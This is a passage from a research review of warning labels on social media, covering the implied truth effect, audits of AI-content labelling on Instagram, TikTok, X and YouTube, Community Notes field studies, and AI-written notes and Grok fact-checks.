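| Model with ChatGPT 3.5's rates | 10 | 180 | 67% | 99% |

The model with a 5% false-alarm rate catches nearly five times as many false headlines as the fact-checkers, but a third of its warnings are wrong. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much each kind of warning changes what people think. In He and colleagues' experiments, a correct "false" verdict lowered trust in a false headline by about 0.8 points, and a wrong one lowered trust in a true headline by about 1 point. Based on those figures, the model's warnings would lower trust in false headlines by a total of 72 points and trust in true headlines by 45. The fact-checkers'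 warnings would lower trust in false headlines by 15 points without reducing trust in true ones. With ChatGPT 3.5's error rates, the loss of trust in true headlines would rise to 180 points.

If both kinds of trust matter equally, the model with 90% detection does more harm than good once it wrongly flags more than 8% of true headlines. If only ten of the 1,000 headlines were false, that limit would fall to 0.7%. A model could therefore be acceptable for checking posts that users have reported but harmful when applied to the whole feed.

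The model misses fewer false headlines than the fact-checkers do, but readers would find each missed one more credible. A Bayesian reader who knows these rates would raise belief in an unlabelled headline from 90% to 99% with the model, but only to 92% with the fact-checkers. Belief in the model's ten missed falsehoods would rise by about 88 percentage points in total, compared with about 141 for the fact-checkers' 81. But if the model caught only half of the false headlines on a day of breaking news, and readers still assumed it caught 90%, belief in the 50 it missed would rise by about 440 points in total, three times as much as with the fact-checkers.

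### The untested implied truth effect

No published experiment appears to have tested the implied truth effect with a language model as the labeller. Horne labelled every false post, so there were no unlabelled false posts to measure. In the older ChatGPT experiment, the second group got an answer for every headline, and He and colleagues required participants to ask about every headline. Horne's data may allow a partial test, since they include 8,196 ratings of true posts, none of which had a warning. These ratings could show whether warnings that name AI raise trust in unlabelled true posts more than warnings that name fact-checkers.

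In the Bayesian model, the effect could be much larger when a model judges the headlines than when fact-checkers do, even if readers think the judging model is mediocre. Suppose a reader believes that half of all headlines are true and that the model checks all of them with 70% accuracy, the average guess in Amaddio and colleagues' first experiment. If that means the model flags 70% of false headlines and 30% of true ones, the reader should give an unlabelled headline a 70% chance of being true, compared with 55% for the trusted but slow fact-checkers in the first worked example.

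A warning from this model would lower belief from 50% to only 30%. The spillover would then be as large as the direct effect, and break-even coverage would be 50%, compared with 9% for those fact-checkers. Telling readers that the model is 97% accurate would strengthen both effects equally and leave break-even coverage at 50%. The figure is high because readers believe the model checks everything, so a platform that runs its model on only some posts would have good reason to tell them.

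Researchers could test whether readers assume that a language model checks every headline by repeating Pennycook and colleagues' accuracy experiment with the same headlines and warnings, but telling one group that the warnings came from fact-checkers and another that they came from a model. If readers do assume this, the second group should believe the untagged false headlines more. Telling a third group that the model had checked only a fifth of the headlines should remove most of the difference.

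## Audits of AI labels on social media platforms

In the experiments, the researchers chose how many fakes to label. Platforms don't publish the share they label, so outsiders have to estimate it. Some auditors collect posts, decide which ones are AI-made and count the labels. Others upload their own AI-made files and check whether a label appears. In 2026 one audit used both methods and found labels on 33% of deepfakes on sensitive topics and 61% of its own uploads. Missing labels mislead readers who overestimate how many fakes are labelled.

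### Deepfakes on sensitive topics

At the end of August 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues opened fresh accounts on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube and searched for 20 keywords. Fifteen were topics where false posts could harm the public, such as "war", "storm" and "migrants". The other five were about AI itself, such as "deepfake". The researchers collected 150 posts per keyword from each platform and kept 10,722 after removing duplicates, older posts and posts with several pictures or videos.

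They then examined a random sample of 500 posts, 400 from the risk keywords and 100 from the AI keywords. A post counted as a deepfake if it realistically showed people, places or events that exist or could exist, and a viewer with weak digital skills might think it was real. Of the 400 risk posts, 43 were deepfakes, and only 14 of those (33%) had an AI label.

The paper's abstract calls these labels "platform-applied", but the count seems to include labels that creators added themselves with the platform's tool. Creators added about 40% of the AI labels on Instagram and TikTok in the full dataset, so the platforms' own systems probably caught fewer than 14. The sample is also small. The 95% confidence interval for the 33% runs from about 20% to 47%, and around 11 deepfakes per platform are too few to rank the four platforms reliably.

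The deepfakes with view counts, including those found through the AI keywords, had a median of 160,000 views and an average of 8 million, so a few posts got most of the views. Whether those few were labelled matters more for what people believe than the share of all deepfakes that were, but the researchers do not report what share of views went to labelled deepfakes.

The next table shows the share of all 10,722 posts that had an AI label. This is not the share of AI-made posts that were labelled, because nobody knows how many of the posts were AI-made.

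| Platform | Risk-keyword posts with an AI label | AI-keyword posts with an AI label | Labels visible without opening the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 19% | 74% | 60% |
| TikTok | 11% | 50% | 100% |
| X | 1% | 18% | 100% |
| YouTube | 5% | 33% | 82% |

On Instagram, two in five labels appeared only in the post's description, one or two clicks away, where few people are likely to look. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* reports that Instagram displayed the "AI info" label more than a trillion times in 29 days of October 2024, and that users clicked on it or took some other action about 60 million times, or roughly once in 17,000 views.

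Meta also counted more than 360 million labelled items on Facebook and 330 million on Instagram in those 29 days. The share of AI-made items that were labelled can't be calculated from these counts either, because the total number of AI-made items is missing. The European Union's public database of moderation decisions doesn't help, since Rijsbosch and colleagues found no way to filter it for labels.

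In the sample of 500, AI-made posts found through the AI keywords had labels much more often than those found through the risk keywords. People who write "madewithai" under a video are presumably more willing to disclose their use of AI and less likely to remove metadata, although the caption may also have helped the platforms' detectors. This fits the earlier argument that labels mostly end up on posts by people who have no reason to hide their use of AI.

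### The limits of judging by eye

Three of the researchers annotated the posts, and at least two judged each post independently. After the first 50 posts, which all three judged, pairs agreed on 84% of decisions about whether a post was a deepfake. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.68. This is respectable, but two experts using the same codebook still disagreed on about one post in six until they discussed it. Some of the disagreement was about the legal definition rather than whether AI had made the post.

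The annotators called a post AI-made only if they saw clear signs of it, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes. They marked 14 posts as unclear. Five posts turned out to have a platform's AI label, although the annotators had spent a long time on each and marked it as unclear or as showing no signs of AI.

If the fakes the auditors missed mostly had no label, real coverage is below 33%. If they overlooked 40 unlabelled deepfakes among the other 357 risk posts, for example, coverage would be 17%, the break-even figure calculated earlier from Pawelczyk and colleagues' experiment. Forty is a lot to overlook, but people working without the original files could have done so. Ordinary viewers have little confidence that they can spot fakes. In a YouGov poll for the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, only 3% said they found it very easy to tell whether an online video was genuine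 or AI-generated, according to Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026).

### Uploading files known to be AI-made

Upload tests avoid this problem because the auditor knows where each file came from. On 21 September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues asked ten AI tools for a realistic picture or video of a person walking down a street. They posted the 17 resulting files on each platform that accepted them and checked for labels after 24 hours. The platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads.

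Fifteen of the 17 files contained a machine-readable sign of their origin. These 15 accounted for 52 of the uploads, and the platforms failed to label 18 of those 52, which made up most of the failures. Nobody in the test tried to hide a file's origin, so the 61% is best read as the labelling rate for honest or careless users.

Indicator, a publication about digital deception, ran a larger test in October 2025. It posted 516 AI-made pictures and videos on five platforms, which labelled 169 of them (33%). Pinterest labelled the largest share, at 55%. TikTok labelled only posts made with its own AI tool.

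In March 2026, Indicator repeated the audit with more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Every platform except Instagram had improved. The table compares the results with those from September.

| Platform | Indicator, October 2025 | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | – | 14% (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | – | 67% | – |
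| Pinterest | 55% | 67% | – |
| TikTok | Own tool only | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| X | – | – | 41% (7 of 17) |
| YouTube | – | About half | 63% (5 of 8) |

### Why the rates do not form a trend

The rates depend heavily on which tools the auditors picked, so the table alone does not show that labelling is improving fast. IPTC, a standards body for news metadata, reports that in March LinkedIn recognised everything from Google and OpenAI but nothing from Meta, while Pinterest recognised content from OpenAI and Meta but not from Google. Their scores of 67% therefore seem to reflect recognising content from two of the three companies. If Indicator had tested only OpenAI's tools, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube would all have scored 100%.

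Part of Instagram's jump from 14% to 82% is probably real. In March, Instagram apparently checked for a metadata field that Meta's own tools fill in, but not for the C2PA format that Google and OpenAI use. In September, it labelled all four test files from Google's and OpenAI's tools. YouTube labelled all of the OpenAI content in March but missed the only OpenAI video in September. This is weak evidence that YouTube got worse, because it is a single file from an unusual source: Rijsbosch and colleagues made the video in OpenAI's Playground, a testing interface for developers.

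Indicator also found that results varied with the device used for the upload. Seventeen files from one account on one day, all made with nearly the same prompt, cannot represent everything people upload.

Audits of posts found on the platforms are also hard to compare. Rijsbosch and colleagues describe a June 2025 audit by the research group AI Forensics, which found labels on about half of the AI content on TikTok and under a quarter of that on Instagram. Unlike Rijsbosch and colleagues, AI Forensics counted hashtags in captions as labels and looked at all AI content, not just deepfakes. A master's thesis by Kuipers from the same year found labels on 52% of YouTube Shorts and 38% of TikTok videos, but it covered only posts with an AI hashtag, whose creators had already disclosed their use of AI. Rijsbosch and colleagues think labelling has improved since these studies but warn that the methods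 differ too much for a direct comparison.

The 33% from October 2025 is the share of Indicator's own test files that got a label. The 33% from August 2026 is a separate measure, the share of deepfakes posted by other people that got one.

### How automatic labels fail

A platform can add a label without the creator's help in four ways, and each misses different content.

The simplest method is for a platform to label content made with its own AI tools, since it already knows the origin. This leaves out content made elsewhere, and Indicator found in October 2025 that Google and Meta regularly failed to label even the content from their own generators.

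Metadata lets platforms label content made with other companies' AI tools, provided that the tool writes a format the platform can read. In March 2026, the formats often did not match. Google and OpenAI both used C2PA, but in different versions, and IPTC says Pinterest could read only OpenAI's. IPTC recommends that AI tools write both C2PA and the older metadata field, so that a platform needs to check for only one.

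Platforms strip most metadata after upload, so a labelled video downloaded from one platform and posted on another may carry no sign of its origin. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the files that Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded again.

A watermark in the picture itself survives uploading better. The main signals left after uploading were those that Google's and OpenAI's verification tools look for. *Google adds AI creation disclosure for ads* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Google already uses its SynthID watermark to label advertisements automatically. But a watermark helps only if the maker of the AI tool adds one and the platform can detect it. Only four of the 17 test files had SynthID.

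Statistical detectors are the only one of the four methods aimed at people who hide the origin of a fake, because they work without anyone's cooperation. YouTube began using one in May 2026. According to its *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*, YouTube adds a label when the creator has not said whether they used AI and the system detects "significant photorealistic AI use". In the September test, YouTube labelled a video from the tool Luma that had a visible watermark but no machine-readable signal. YouTube's share of labelled posts also rose sharply for videos uploaded from July 2026, though a surge in new AI content could have caused that too.

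Detectors sometimes label genuine videos and miss AI-generated ones, so YouTube lets creators remove a label they think is wrong, unless the video came from YouTube's own tools or has C2PA metadata showing that it is fully AI-generated. The company mentions no review of other removals. A film-maker can therefore quickly remove a wrong label from genuine footage, but someone with a deceptive video and no metadata can presumably remove a correct label just as easily.

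X is also experimenting with automated labels that state how a post used AI and why the system flagged it. Its head of brand safety, Michael O'Herlihy, showed examples in November 2026. Hutchinson (2026), in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*, reports that creators can use these reasons to dispute a label, and that X hopes to train the system on their responses. O'Herlihy said X now relies more on automated tagging because it is much faster. In August, only 1% of the risk-keyword posts on X had AI labels. Creators' feedback may also be a poor guide to the posts X fails to label, because someone trying to deceive people will not report a missing label.

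### Genuine photographs with an AI label

Meta's 2024 "Made with AI" label was applied too widely. It relied on metadata from editing software, and several Photoshop tools triggered it even when AI had changed 1% or less of the picture, according to PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash* (2024). Meta renamed the label "AI info", then announced a second change that September to make it less of a penalty for photographers who had used AI to adjust a real photo, as PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024) reports.

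Users were complaining again two years later. gen-ai.news' *Instagram’s AI detection is a mess (again)* (2026) describes users whose pictures got an AI label after they had removed a background in the design program Canva, while AI-generated images were not labelled. Qué!'s *Etiquetas de IA en Instagram* (2026) reports the same two problems. Neither outlet counted cases, so their reports don't show how often these errors happen.

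Whether a label on an edited photo is an error also depends on which edits one thinks should be labelled. Gen-ai.news calls background removal an ordinary technique that has nothing to do with generative AI. The European Commission's guidelines exempt cropping and colour adjustment, but treat removing or replacing objects as manipulation if it changes the picture's meaning or substance. Cutting out a portrait for a poster would probably not count as manipulation, but moving a politician from one crowd to another would, even though the metadata might be the same for both.

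Neither YouTube nor X has given an error rate for its detector. Of the 323 annotated posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues did not identify as generated or manipulated, five had an AI label. This gives a rough upper limit for the false-alarm rate of about 1.5% if all five labels were wrong, though the rate would be zero if the annotators had missed five convincing fakes. The figure is weak evidence about statistical detectors, because the sample consisted mainly of videos, whereas the complaints are about photographs, and most of its labels probably came from creators or metadata.

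The consequences of wrong labels have recently become more serious. On 2 December 2026, Meta extended its disclosure rule on Facebook and Instagram to realistic AI-made images. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, reports that Meta will limit the reach of undisclosed AI content it detects and stop recommending accounts that repeatedly post it. Bell (2026), in *Meta will start penalizing accounts that don't label 'realistic' AI content*, also reports the penalty.

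A creator whose post loses reach can either declare that it is AI-made or ask for a review. A photographer with a genuine picture of breaking news might get it seen sooner by falsely declaring it AI-made, but this would mislabel the kind of picture people most need to trust. Meta can also penalise only the posts it detects. If it relies mostly on metadata, under the new rule it will catch creators who forget to declare AI use more often than those who mean to deceive.

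### Legal duties to label

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable way. Systems already on the market had four more months to comply. The article also requires anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake to disclose this visibly, unless they are acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity. Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that this exemption could cover a large share of social media users.

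The Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks, for example to elections or public health. The act lists prominent markings on deepfakes as one way to reduce these risks but does not strictly require them. This provision covers generated or manipulated content whatever the technique, so footage from a realistic video game counts if someone passes it off as a real war. Neither the act nor its guidance specifies what a label should look like or how many mistakes are acceptable.

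China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require AI services to add visible labels and hidden metadata, and require platforms to check for the metadata. California's AI Transparency Act requires large AI providers to embed origin data in pictures, video and audio. A 2025 amendment extends the duties to large platforms, which from 2027 must show users the origin data they find.

All of these rules depend on how the content was made. Even the European definition of a deepfake covers only generated or manipulated content, so a platform could comply fully without labelling any real photograph that has a false caption.

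### What AI-made misinformation looks like

Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, written with the University of Westminster, examines 112 pieces of misinformation made or altered by AI that circulated in Britain between January 2025 and March 2026. They include videos, fabricated audio, manipulated images and false statements by chatbots, and together they drew tens of millions of views. They are not a representative sample.

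Full Fact judged that 94 of the 112 gave people a substantially false or misleading idea, while the other 18 were inaccurate only in a narrow sense. It found that 46 could realistically cause a specific harm, such as financial loss from a scam, damage to health from a false treatment, or violence during unrest, and that the other 66 had little or no potential to do so. Of the 58 outcomes Full Fact considered, 39 could affect a large part of society rather than a single victim, for example by influencing political attitudes or climate policy.

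An AI label would look the same on all of these, whether the item was a fraudulent investment advert or a harmless joke that some people believed. Some would also be hard to label. A chatbot's false answer has no post to put a label on unless somebody shares it. Rijsbosch and colleagues found compilations of mostly real clips with a deepfake hidden among them, and a label on the whole video would not show viewers which part to doubt.

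AI-generated content is a growing minority of the misinformation that fact-checkers deal with. *AMMeBa* (2024), a survey of fact-checked claims that involved images or other media, found that simple methods still made up the majority in November 2023. It singles out the oldest of these methods, putting real media in a false context. According to Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026), false AI-generated content now makes up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks. Gulf Today reports that a Full Fact report from June 2026 also warned that misleading use of genuine information is more common than outright fabrication.

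These figures allow a rough estimate of the share of all false posts that get an AI label, which is the coverage that matters for belief. If a quarter of false posts are AI-made and platforms label a third of those, about 8% of false posts get an AI label. The two shares come from different countries and kinds of post, and fact-checkers do not choose claims at random, so the true figure could easily be half or double that. But 8% is well below the 17% break-even estimate, which would apply if unlabelled falsehoods of every kind gained as much belief as the unlabelled pictures in Pawelczyk and colleagues' experiment. To reach 17%, platforms would have to label about two-thirds of AI-made falsehoods, twice the share that Rijsbosch and colleagues found.

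## Field studies of labels and notes on live platforms

Popular posts are more likely to get a label, so a simple comparison of labelled and unlabelled posts can make labels appear to increase sharing. The best field studies avoid this by comparing each labelled post with similar posts that were spreading at the same rate. Most of them examine Community Notes on X. A note roughly halves the reposts that come after it, but most of the sharing usually happens before the note appears. No published field study appears to have measured how notes or labels affect posts that don't have them.

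### Twitter's labels on Donald Trump's tweets

In *The Impact of Twitter Labels on Misinformation Spread and User Engagement*, Papakyriakopoulos and Goodman (2022) studied the warnings Twitter put on Donald Trump's false tweets about the 2020 election. Overall, the labels did not change how much users shared the tweets or engaged with them, but labels whose wording overlapped with the tweet reduced engagement.

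Twitter chose which tweets to label and presumably picked those it considered most harmful. Those tweets might have spread even further without the labels. The result also concerns a single politician with an unusually loyal audience, so it is weak evidence about labels in general.

### How researchers isolate the effect of a note

X displays a note only if enough raters who usually disagree find it helpful, so many posts have a proposed note that the public never sees. These posts are a good comparison for posts with displayed notes, because somebody thought they were misleading too.

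Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts with a proposed note between March and June 2023. X displayed a note on 6,757 of them. For each of these, the researchers built a synthetic control, a weighted average of posts without a displayed note. They chose the weights so that the average closely matched the noted post's views, likes, replies and reposts in the hours before the note appeared. The estimated effect is the difference between the noted post and its synthetic control after the note appeared. As a check, they repeated the analysis as if each note had appeared an hour earlier and found no effect during that hour, as expected.

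In the 48 hours after a note appeared, posts gained 46.1% fewer reposts, 44.1% fewer likes, 21.9% fewer replies and 13.5% fewer views than their synthetic controls. Part of the drop in reposts came from fewer people seeing the posts, but reposts per view also fell by about 38%. In an earlier randomised test by X, notes reduced users' likes and reposts of misleading posts by 25% to 34%.

In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) used difference-in-differences. They measured how reposts of noted posts changed when the note appeared, then subtracted the change over the same hours in matched posts whose notes never appeared. This works if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, as they did in the hours before the note. Notes reduced reposts by an average of 62.0% over the 12 hours after they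 appeared. A later University of Giessen summary with the same title gives 61.2%.

The two studies agree more closely than their averages suggest. Chuai and colleagues covered October 2022 to June 2024, and the effect grew from about 25% in the first month to 70% by the end. For the months that Slaughter and colleagues studied, Chuai and colleagues estimated reductions of 46% to 55%.

Neither method can fully rule out that something else reduced interest in the post when the note appeared. If a news report debunks a claim, raters may agree on a note just as users lose interest in the post. But Slaughter and colleagues got similar results when they used only comparison posts whose notes had scored highly with raters, so this is probably not a large problem.

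A more important limitation for studying the implied truth effect is that the comparison posts also appeared on a platform with notes. If people are more willing to share a post because it has no note, the comparison posts were shared more as a result, and the estimates combine that increase with the drop in sharing of noted posts. In Pennycook and colleagues' sharing experiment, the "FALSE" stamp reduced sharing by 46% compared with the control group, but by 56% compared with unstamped false headlines in the group that saw stamps. Researchers who could make only the second comparison would overstate the stamp's direct effect and miss the increase in sharing of unstamped headlines.

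### Notes that arrive late

Over a post's whole life, the effect of a note is much smaller. Slaughter and colleagues estimate that notes reduced total reposts by 11.6%, likes by 13.3% and views by 5.5%. Without notes, only about a quarter of these posts' reposts would have come after the time the note was attached.

The table shows how the effect on reposts varied with the time between the post and the note.

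| Time until the note appeared | Fall in reposts after the note | Fall in total reposts |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

Posts that get a quick note may also differ from the rest in other ways, so speed may not explain the whole pattern. When notes took more than 47 hours to appear, likes still fell, but views were 13.6% higher and replies 27.0% higher than expected, perhaps because the notes drew attention to posts that people had stopped looking at.

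In Chuai and colleagues' data, the median note appeared 18.1 hours after the post. Within 6.25 hours, noted posts had on average received half of the reposts they would get in their first 36 hours.

This delay also helps explain an apparent contradiction. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) found that engagement with misleading tweets did not fall relative to other fact-checked tweets when X expanded the programme. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) lists a null result of this kind and the reduction of about 60% as conflicting evidence. Both results can be right, because a note can greatly reduce later reposts but barely change total engagement if most of it came before the note.

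### Misleading posts without a note

Nobody knows what share of misleading posts on X never get a note, since that would require a list of all misleading posts. The partial estimates given earlier are high. About 80% of the X posts that AFP's US bureau had fact-checked had no note, and 93% of the posts that Grok judged false in Wack and Warren's sample had none either. Wack and Warren used notes data from seven months after people had questioned the posts, so few of the false posts without a note are likely to get one later. Nobody had proposed a note for 84.4% of all the posts in their sample, true or false.

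As a rough estimate, if 7% of false posts get a note and each note prevents 11.6% of a post's reposts, notes prevent about 0.8% of all reposts of false posts. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because noted posts are more popular than average and X may now display notes faster than in 2023.

The benefit is so small that a 0.9% rise in reposts of the other false posts would cancel it. The rise in Pennycook and colleagues' sharing experiment was more than 20%, but X users see so few notes that there may be no rise there. The field studies are compatible with either possibility.

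### What authors do after a note

Some authors delete a post once it has a note. In Chuai and colleagues' data, authors deleted 17.3% of posts with a displayed note and 9.8% of posts without one. Researchers at the University of Rochester and two other universities found that authors were 32% more likely to delete posts with public notes than posts with only private ones.

Notes do not seem to make corrected users more careful afterwards. Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a note appeared on a post, or before and after the equivalent time for matched posts whose notes never appeared. After a first note, the number of original posts users wrote changed by −0.1% relative to the comparison group (95% confidence interval −2.7%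 to 2.6%). The number of misleading posts, as judged by a GPT model, did not change significantly either.

The quarter of accounts that had posted the most misleading content before the note increased their posting by 10.2% afterwards. There is weaker evidence that they also produced 8.3% more misleading posts. An author who reacts to a note by posting more adds to the number of misleading posts without notes. This spillover affects what authors write rather than what readers believe or share.

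### Engagement with posts labelled as AI-made

Two studies from 2026 found that people engage less with posts that carry an AI label, but only one of them uses data from a live platform. The other, by Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer, consists of two online experiments with almost 700 participants, which Sørensen describes in *AI labels reduce social media engagement*. Participants saw identical posts labelled as human-made, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. For emotional content, such as a travel influencer's sunset, emotional engagement was about 46 percentage points lower with the label "AI-generated" and 24 points lower with "AI-enhanced". For factual content, the drops were about 27 and 13 points.

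*Made with AI* (2024), a working paper by Carney, Riveros and Tully, uses experiments and field data to study AI disclosure. The field data compare TikTok posts from before and after the platform made disclosure mandatory. Science Says' *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement* summarises a 2026 version with 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, and reports that posts disclosed as AI-made got 7% to 8% fewer likes.

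Comparing disclosed and undisclosed posts from the same month would confuse the label's effect with differences between the people who use it and those who don't. Comparing posts from before and after the rule helps with this, though other changes on TikTok at the same time could still distort the result. The loss may be much smaller than in the survey experiments because many TikTok users never notice the label. Emotional engagement in a survey is also a different measure from likes on a post.

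Even a loss of 7% or 8% gives creators a reason not to disclose. In Wu and colleagues' model, creators weigh this loss against the risk of getting caught. Suppose disclosure reduces a post's likes by 7.5% and the platform catches a third of creators who don't disclose. Disclosure would then be the better choice only if getting caught reduced likes by more than 22.5%. Seeger and colleagues' results suggest that the label reduces likes more on emotional content, which would raise the threshold there.

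Creators who don't intend to deceive viewers also have an incentive not to disclose AI use. One creator interviewed for *Unspectacular Feed* had used AI to fit magazine pictures to a layout without disclosing it. The creator considered these edits minor and worried that viewers would assume the whole post was AI-generated and scroll past. Rijsbosch and colleagues also warn that lost engagement could discourage disclosure.

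Platforms lose engagement too. Wessel thinks many of them make AI labels easy to overlook so that they can meet transparency rules without putting users off. A discreet label reduces a creator's engagement less, but only because fewer people notice the label.

### Community Notes written by AI

Language models write many of the notes on X. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed the system X now uses, in which both people and models write notes but only people rate them. The first AI writer joined in September 2025. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the daily number of notes rated helpful, from human and AI writers combined, rose by 86.0% over the following year.

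Miller and colleagues work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, which owns the largest AI note writer, the Community Writer. In June 2026, the Community Writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that reached the public. Of the posts with a displayed note, 42% had notes only from AI and 30% had notes only from people. Some of the 42% might have received a human note if an AI had not written one first. When the Community Writer and somebody else both proposed a note on the same post, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time.

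The Community Writer takes posts only from lists that X compiles when users request a note or ask Grok whether a post is true. Posts on the longest list account for only 8.1% of post views on X. A classifier then discards 83% of that list as unlikely to get a note that raters find helpful, partly because posts with few viewers rarely collect the ten or so ratings a note needs. Of the 682,889 posts on the list in June, 8,981 got a proposed note from the Community Writer at that stage, and 946 got one that raters found helpful. Others got a note after moving to shorter lists.

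The Community Writer also uses past ratings to predict which notes people will find helpful. This probably steers it towards claims that people of different political views can agree are false. Posts that divide raters may still go without a note, however many notes AI can write.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It wrote 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. Raters knew which notes came from AI. On a scale from 0 ("not helpful") to 1 ("helpful"), left-leaning and neutral raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. Raters' comments suggest they found the AI notes more neutral and better sourced.

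Despite these ratings, X displayed 13.1% of the AI notes, compared with 18.0% of the human ones. AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings, which lowers a note's score. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human ones (0.21 versus 0.18).

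The AI notes had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. They did best on subjects with established authorities, such as medicine, whereas there may be no reliable source to consult about a new fake picture. If a note says that a picture is out of context, a filter in the Community Writer requires the linked source to show exactly the same picture.

Raters in both studies judged whether notes were helpful, not whether they were true. They rated few AI notes badly. In Li and Bakker's test, 1.1% of the AI notes ended up with the status "not helpful", compared with 4.1% of the human notes. But a fluent note with a mistake that few raters can recognise could still reach the public. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a system in which, for up to two weeks, a model uses raters' suggestions to rewrite a note they find unhelpful. That corrects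 the mistakes raters notice, but may also make a note more persuasive without making it more accurate.

### Grok as a fact-checker

X users also ask chatbots to check claims. Renault and colleagues counted 1,555,275 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) examined a random sample of 169,137 exchanges with Grok from March to May 2025 and found that the user wanted to verify something in 17.8% of them.

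People who asked Grok to verify a post typically did so about six hours after it appeared. Grok's median response time across all requests was 2.7 minutes. For 85.7% of the posts that eventually got a helpful note, somebody had asked Grok before the note appeared. But the median Grok reply had only 44 views and no likes or reposts, so most people who saw the original post never saw the answer.

Grok agrees with professional fact-checkers on fewer than 60% of such posts, but it rarely contradicts a note in public. In Wack and Warren's sample, fewer than 2% of the posts that Grok judged true displayed a note calling them misleading. This is only mildly reassuring, because so few posts have a note at all.

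Grok's replies probably produce only a small implied truth effect. Readers of a feed rarely see its verdicts on other posts, so they have little reason to notice when a post has none. In 2025, the number of times people asked Grok about a post did not predict whether it would get a helpful note. Requests may now be more closely linked to notes, because X uses them to compile lists of posts for AI note writers. More of the posts that users question could then get notes that everybody sees, and readers could become more likely to notice when a note is missing.

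### Measuring the effect on posts without a label

Slaughter and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot test for an implied truth effect. The TikTok study has a similar problem, because if AI labels made undisclosed posts more appealing, that would account for part of the gap in likes.

A platform could measure the spillover by randomly assigning the share of labels that each user sees. It would first hide the labels on a random tenth of labelled posts from everyone in the experiment, which would provide a set of unlabelled posts that fact-checkers or raters had already found misleading. Each user would then see none, 10%, 50% or all of the remaining labels. If labels have an implied truth effect, users who see more labels should share more of the posts with hidden labels. The posts' popularity could not explain such a difference, because every group would see the same posts.

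The platform would have to rank posts the same way for every group. It would also have to assign whole clusters of connected users to the same group, because one person's reposts change what their followers see. The platform could give some users a short survey on which posts they believe and what share of false posts they think gets a label. A study of AI labels would need this survey, since likes and reposts do not show whether someone thinks a picture is real.

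Hiding warnings raises an ethical problem, though the platform could exclude posts that might cause serious harm from the experiment. X may already have some of the necessary data from its randomised test. If the control group saw no notes at all, X could check whether those users shared posts that had no note less often than users who saw notes.

The experiment would have to be very large. In Slaughter and colleagues' data, posts received about one repost per 1,300 views. At that rate, the experiment would need more than half a million views of the posts with hidden labels in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% rise in sharing. Detecting a 1% rise, roughly enough to cancel the benefit of notes in the earlier estimate, would take about 200 million. Both figures assume that every view is independent, so the real requirements would be higher.

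Outside researchers cannot run this experiment on X or Instagram without the company's help. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026), in *Open Platform Field Experiments*, point out that Bluesky, an open social network, lets outsiders build their own feeds, apps and moderation services. Researchers could recruit Bluesky users and show each a different share of labels. If each volunteer saw 50 of the posts with hidden labels in a month, the researchers would need about 11,000 volunteers per group to detect a 20% rise in sharing, but about four million to detect a 1% rise.
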